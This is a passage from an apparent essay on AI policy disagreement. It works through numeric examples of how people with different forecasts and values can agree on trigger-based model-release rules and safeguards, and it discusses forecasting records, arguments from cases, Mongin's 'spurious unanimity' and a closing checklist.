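People who can't agree on what will happen may still agree on what to do if it does. Suppose a rule lets companies publish any model unless a laboratory trial finds that it makes novices much better at producing a virus. Ana puts the chance that some model will fail the trial by 2030 at 60%, and Ben puts it at 10%. They agree that withholding such a model would lower the chance of a misuse disaster by 1 point and raise the chance of permanent concentration by 0.05 points. Withholding it would be worth +9 to Ana (10 − 1) and +5.5 to Ben (10 − 4.5).

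The rule's value, multiplied by the chance that the rule ever applies, is +5.4 to Ana and +0.55 to Ben. Their different forecasts affect how much they care about the rule, but both can sign it.

Monitoring the trigger must not be too burdensome, though. If the trials delayed every release, and Ana and Ben each counted that as a loss of 1, Ana's total would still be +4.4 but Ben's would be −0.45. A person who thinks a danger is unlikely has little reason to accept a loss to monitor it.

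The trigger also has to come before the harm, because nobody can recall published weights. The two sides should write down in advance who runs the trial, what result counts as a failure, what happens after a failure and when the restriction ends. Otherwise they may argue about these terms again when a model fails.

### What a forecasting record can show

When neither side can test a forecast, they often argue about whose judgment to trust. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments those leaders expected within six months generally took six to eighteen.

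Some of the errors were very large. Todd was more optimistic than most when he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected that it would take until about 2054 for AI to first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which are some of the most famous in mathematics. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

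The record differs for other forecasters and questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. Its forecast for the hacking benchmark Cybench was 20 points too low. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later at about 75%. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

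These results are good evidence of how quickly AI is gaining abilities. Anyone who expected little misuse before 2040 because they thought capable models were decades away should revise that forecast.

Eighteen months without a catastrophe is only weak evidence about the chance of one by 2100. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median forecast for that chance was 20% and the skeptics' was 0.12%. If each risk were spread evenly over the years, the concerned group would have expected about a 99.5% chance of getting through 18 months safely, and the skeptics almost 100%. Someone who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right would now give the skeptics a 50.1% chance of being right.

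How much Todd's findings should change someone's forecast of long-run risk depends on the reasons behind that forecast. A skeptic who expected dangerous AI to arrive in the 23rd century has good reason to reconsider. Another may believe that people could control even a superintelligent system, and a wrong forecast of AI's progress in mathematics doesn't count much against that belief.

A good record on ordinary questions may not carry over to forecasts of a policy's effects. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how well AI forecasters do on other kinds, including conditional questions about what would follow if a particular party won. Forecasting a law's effects is harder still, because the forecaster also has to separate them from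 the effects of the circumstances that led to the law.

### Arguing about values

People who disagree about values can still give each other reasons, for example by arguing from cases. Ben might ask Ana to imagine a healthy adult whose kind guardian makes all her important decisions for the rest of her life. She has friends and comforts, but no court will ever end the guardianship. If Ana considers this a terrible wrong, Ben can ask why she gives only −20 to a regime that does something similar to billions of people.

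Ana might answer that people under the regime could still choose their own work and partners. Ben can then change the case so that the woman makes those choices herself but can never leave or replace her guardian. If Ana no longer minds much, they have learned that she cares mainly about private freedom. If she still minds, she may need to revise her −20.

Ana can in turn point out to Ben that most people in history had no say in who ruled them, yet few of us think their lives were nearly worthless. Ben might reply that their descendants could still win a say. If so, his −90 comes mostly from the regime's permanence, and he should then care more about safeguards that would let people remove their rulers than about ones that would make the rulers gentler.

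People who disagree can also ask whether each outcome is reversible. Anyone unsure of their own values has a reason to prefer mistakes they can correct. A company that withholds a model can still publish it next year, but it can't undo publication. This doesn't always favor waiting, because deaths that occur while a cure is delayed are irreversible too.

Who bears the harm can also matter. In Denver, the policymakers listed harm to bystanders separately from serious injury, although the experts' ratings for the two were almost the same. One reason to separate them is that bystanders have done nothing to invite the risk. If someone would mind an AI disaster less when its victims had knowingly accepted the danger in return for a benefit, they are objecting partly to unfairness. Requiring developers to insure against harm to outsiders might address the unfairness without making a disaster any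 less likely.

Finally, people should apply the same values to every policy. Suppose Ben supports subsidies for the leading American AI companies. He thinks they would lower the chance of takeover by 0.5 points but raise the chance of permanent concentration by 2 points. By his own values, the subsidies come to 50 − 180 = −130. He can stop supporting them, revise the −90 he gave permanent concentration, or name a benefit missing from the list. If he fears concentrated power in Washington more than in Silicon Valley, the two need separate rows.

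### Bargaining over safeguards

If Ana and Ben still disagree about how bad concentration is, they can try to make it less likely. They might amend the closed-weights law so that companies must sell access to everyone on equal terms and let outside researchers inspect their models, and so that the law expires after three years unless Congress renews it. If both thought these safeguards would reduce the law's effect on concentration to +0.1 points and change nothing else, Ana's total would be 30 − 2 = +28 and Ben's would be 13 − 9 = +4. Both could then vote for the law without changing their values.

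The safeguards could also weaken the law. If outside inspection made the weights easier to steal and halved the law's benefits, Ben's total would be 6.5 − 9 = −2.5, and he would oppose the law again. He also has to believe that the safeguards would last. The bargain therefore replaces an argument about values with more forecasts, which helps only if those forecasts are easier to check. Bargaining won't help with someone who thinks the law is wrong whatever it achieves.

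People with different priorities don't always need to bargain. Bristow and colleagues suggest that one institution can assign different concerns to different teams. A government office could have one group work on misuse and another on concentrated power, if its budget can support both.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Two people may support the same policy only because they disagree both about what it will do and about whether that would be good. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this "spurious unanimity". His example is a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbor. Some people in the poor country hate the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring in many foreign goods and ideas. The others love the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring only a little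 more convenience. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives a starker example, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

The same thing could happen with a central AI project. Dana wants the US to dominate the world, values this at +50, and thinks the project would make it 4 points more likely. Eli values American dominance at −50 but thinks the project would be so slow that it would make it 4 points less likely. Both support the project:

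| | Dana's values | Eli's values |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's forecast | +200 | −200 |
| Eli's forecast | −200 | +200 |

The swap test's four diagnoses apply to people with opposite verdicts. A study of opponents alone would miss Dana and Eli, who both support the project but disagree as deeply as any opponents. If new evidence brought them to the same forecast, one of them would turn against the project, unless they both concluded that the project had no effect on American dominance.

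Mongin argues that when everyone wants a policy but for conflicting reasons, their agreement gives an outside observer no reason to favor it. In his example, an international organization shouldn't cite the people's agreement as grounds for funding the bridge. He doesn't conclude that the bridge is a bad idea, and he treats voters' right to get what they vote for as a separate matter. Congress could legitimately create an AI project with votes from people like Dana and Eli, but their agreement wouldn't be evidence that the project was good.

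Support for a rule with a trigger is especially likely to depend on a forecast. Ben might agree to restrict any model that fails a trial only because he is sure that none ever will. Ana can find out by asking whether he would still support the restriction if a model failed.

Even people who agree on their forecasts for compatible reasons can mislead an observer. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Someone who draws a white ball will assume that the other person probably drew a black one, and so will estimate that one white ball was probably drawn in total. If both give this estimate, an observer can work out that both drew white and the total is two. Two AI companies could make the same mistake if each found one worrying test result, dismissed it as a fluke and told the government that the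 risk was low. They should share their evidence as well as their conclusions.

### A checklist

These questions can help a reader judge whether the two sides have separated their values from their forecasts well:

- Are they judging the same policy, against the same alternative, over the same period?
- Would they sort a dozen borderline futures into the same rows of their list?
- Has each side said how bad every outcome would be if it were certain to happen?
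- Do their forecasts describe what the policy would cause, or partly what its adoption would reveal about the world?
- Has anyone recalculated both verdicts with the other side's values and then with the other side's forecasts, including when the two sides agree?
- Could a small change in one number reverse a verdict?
- Can each side name a finding that would change its forecast, and say what it would then do?
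- Has each side stated any objection that the numbers leave out, such as a moral rule or a missing outcome?
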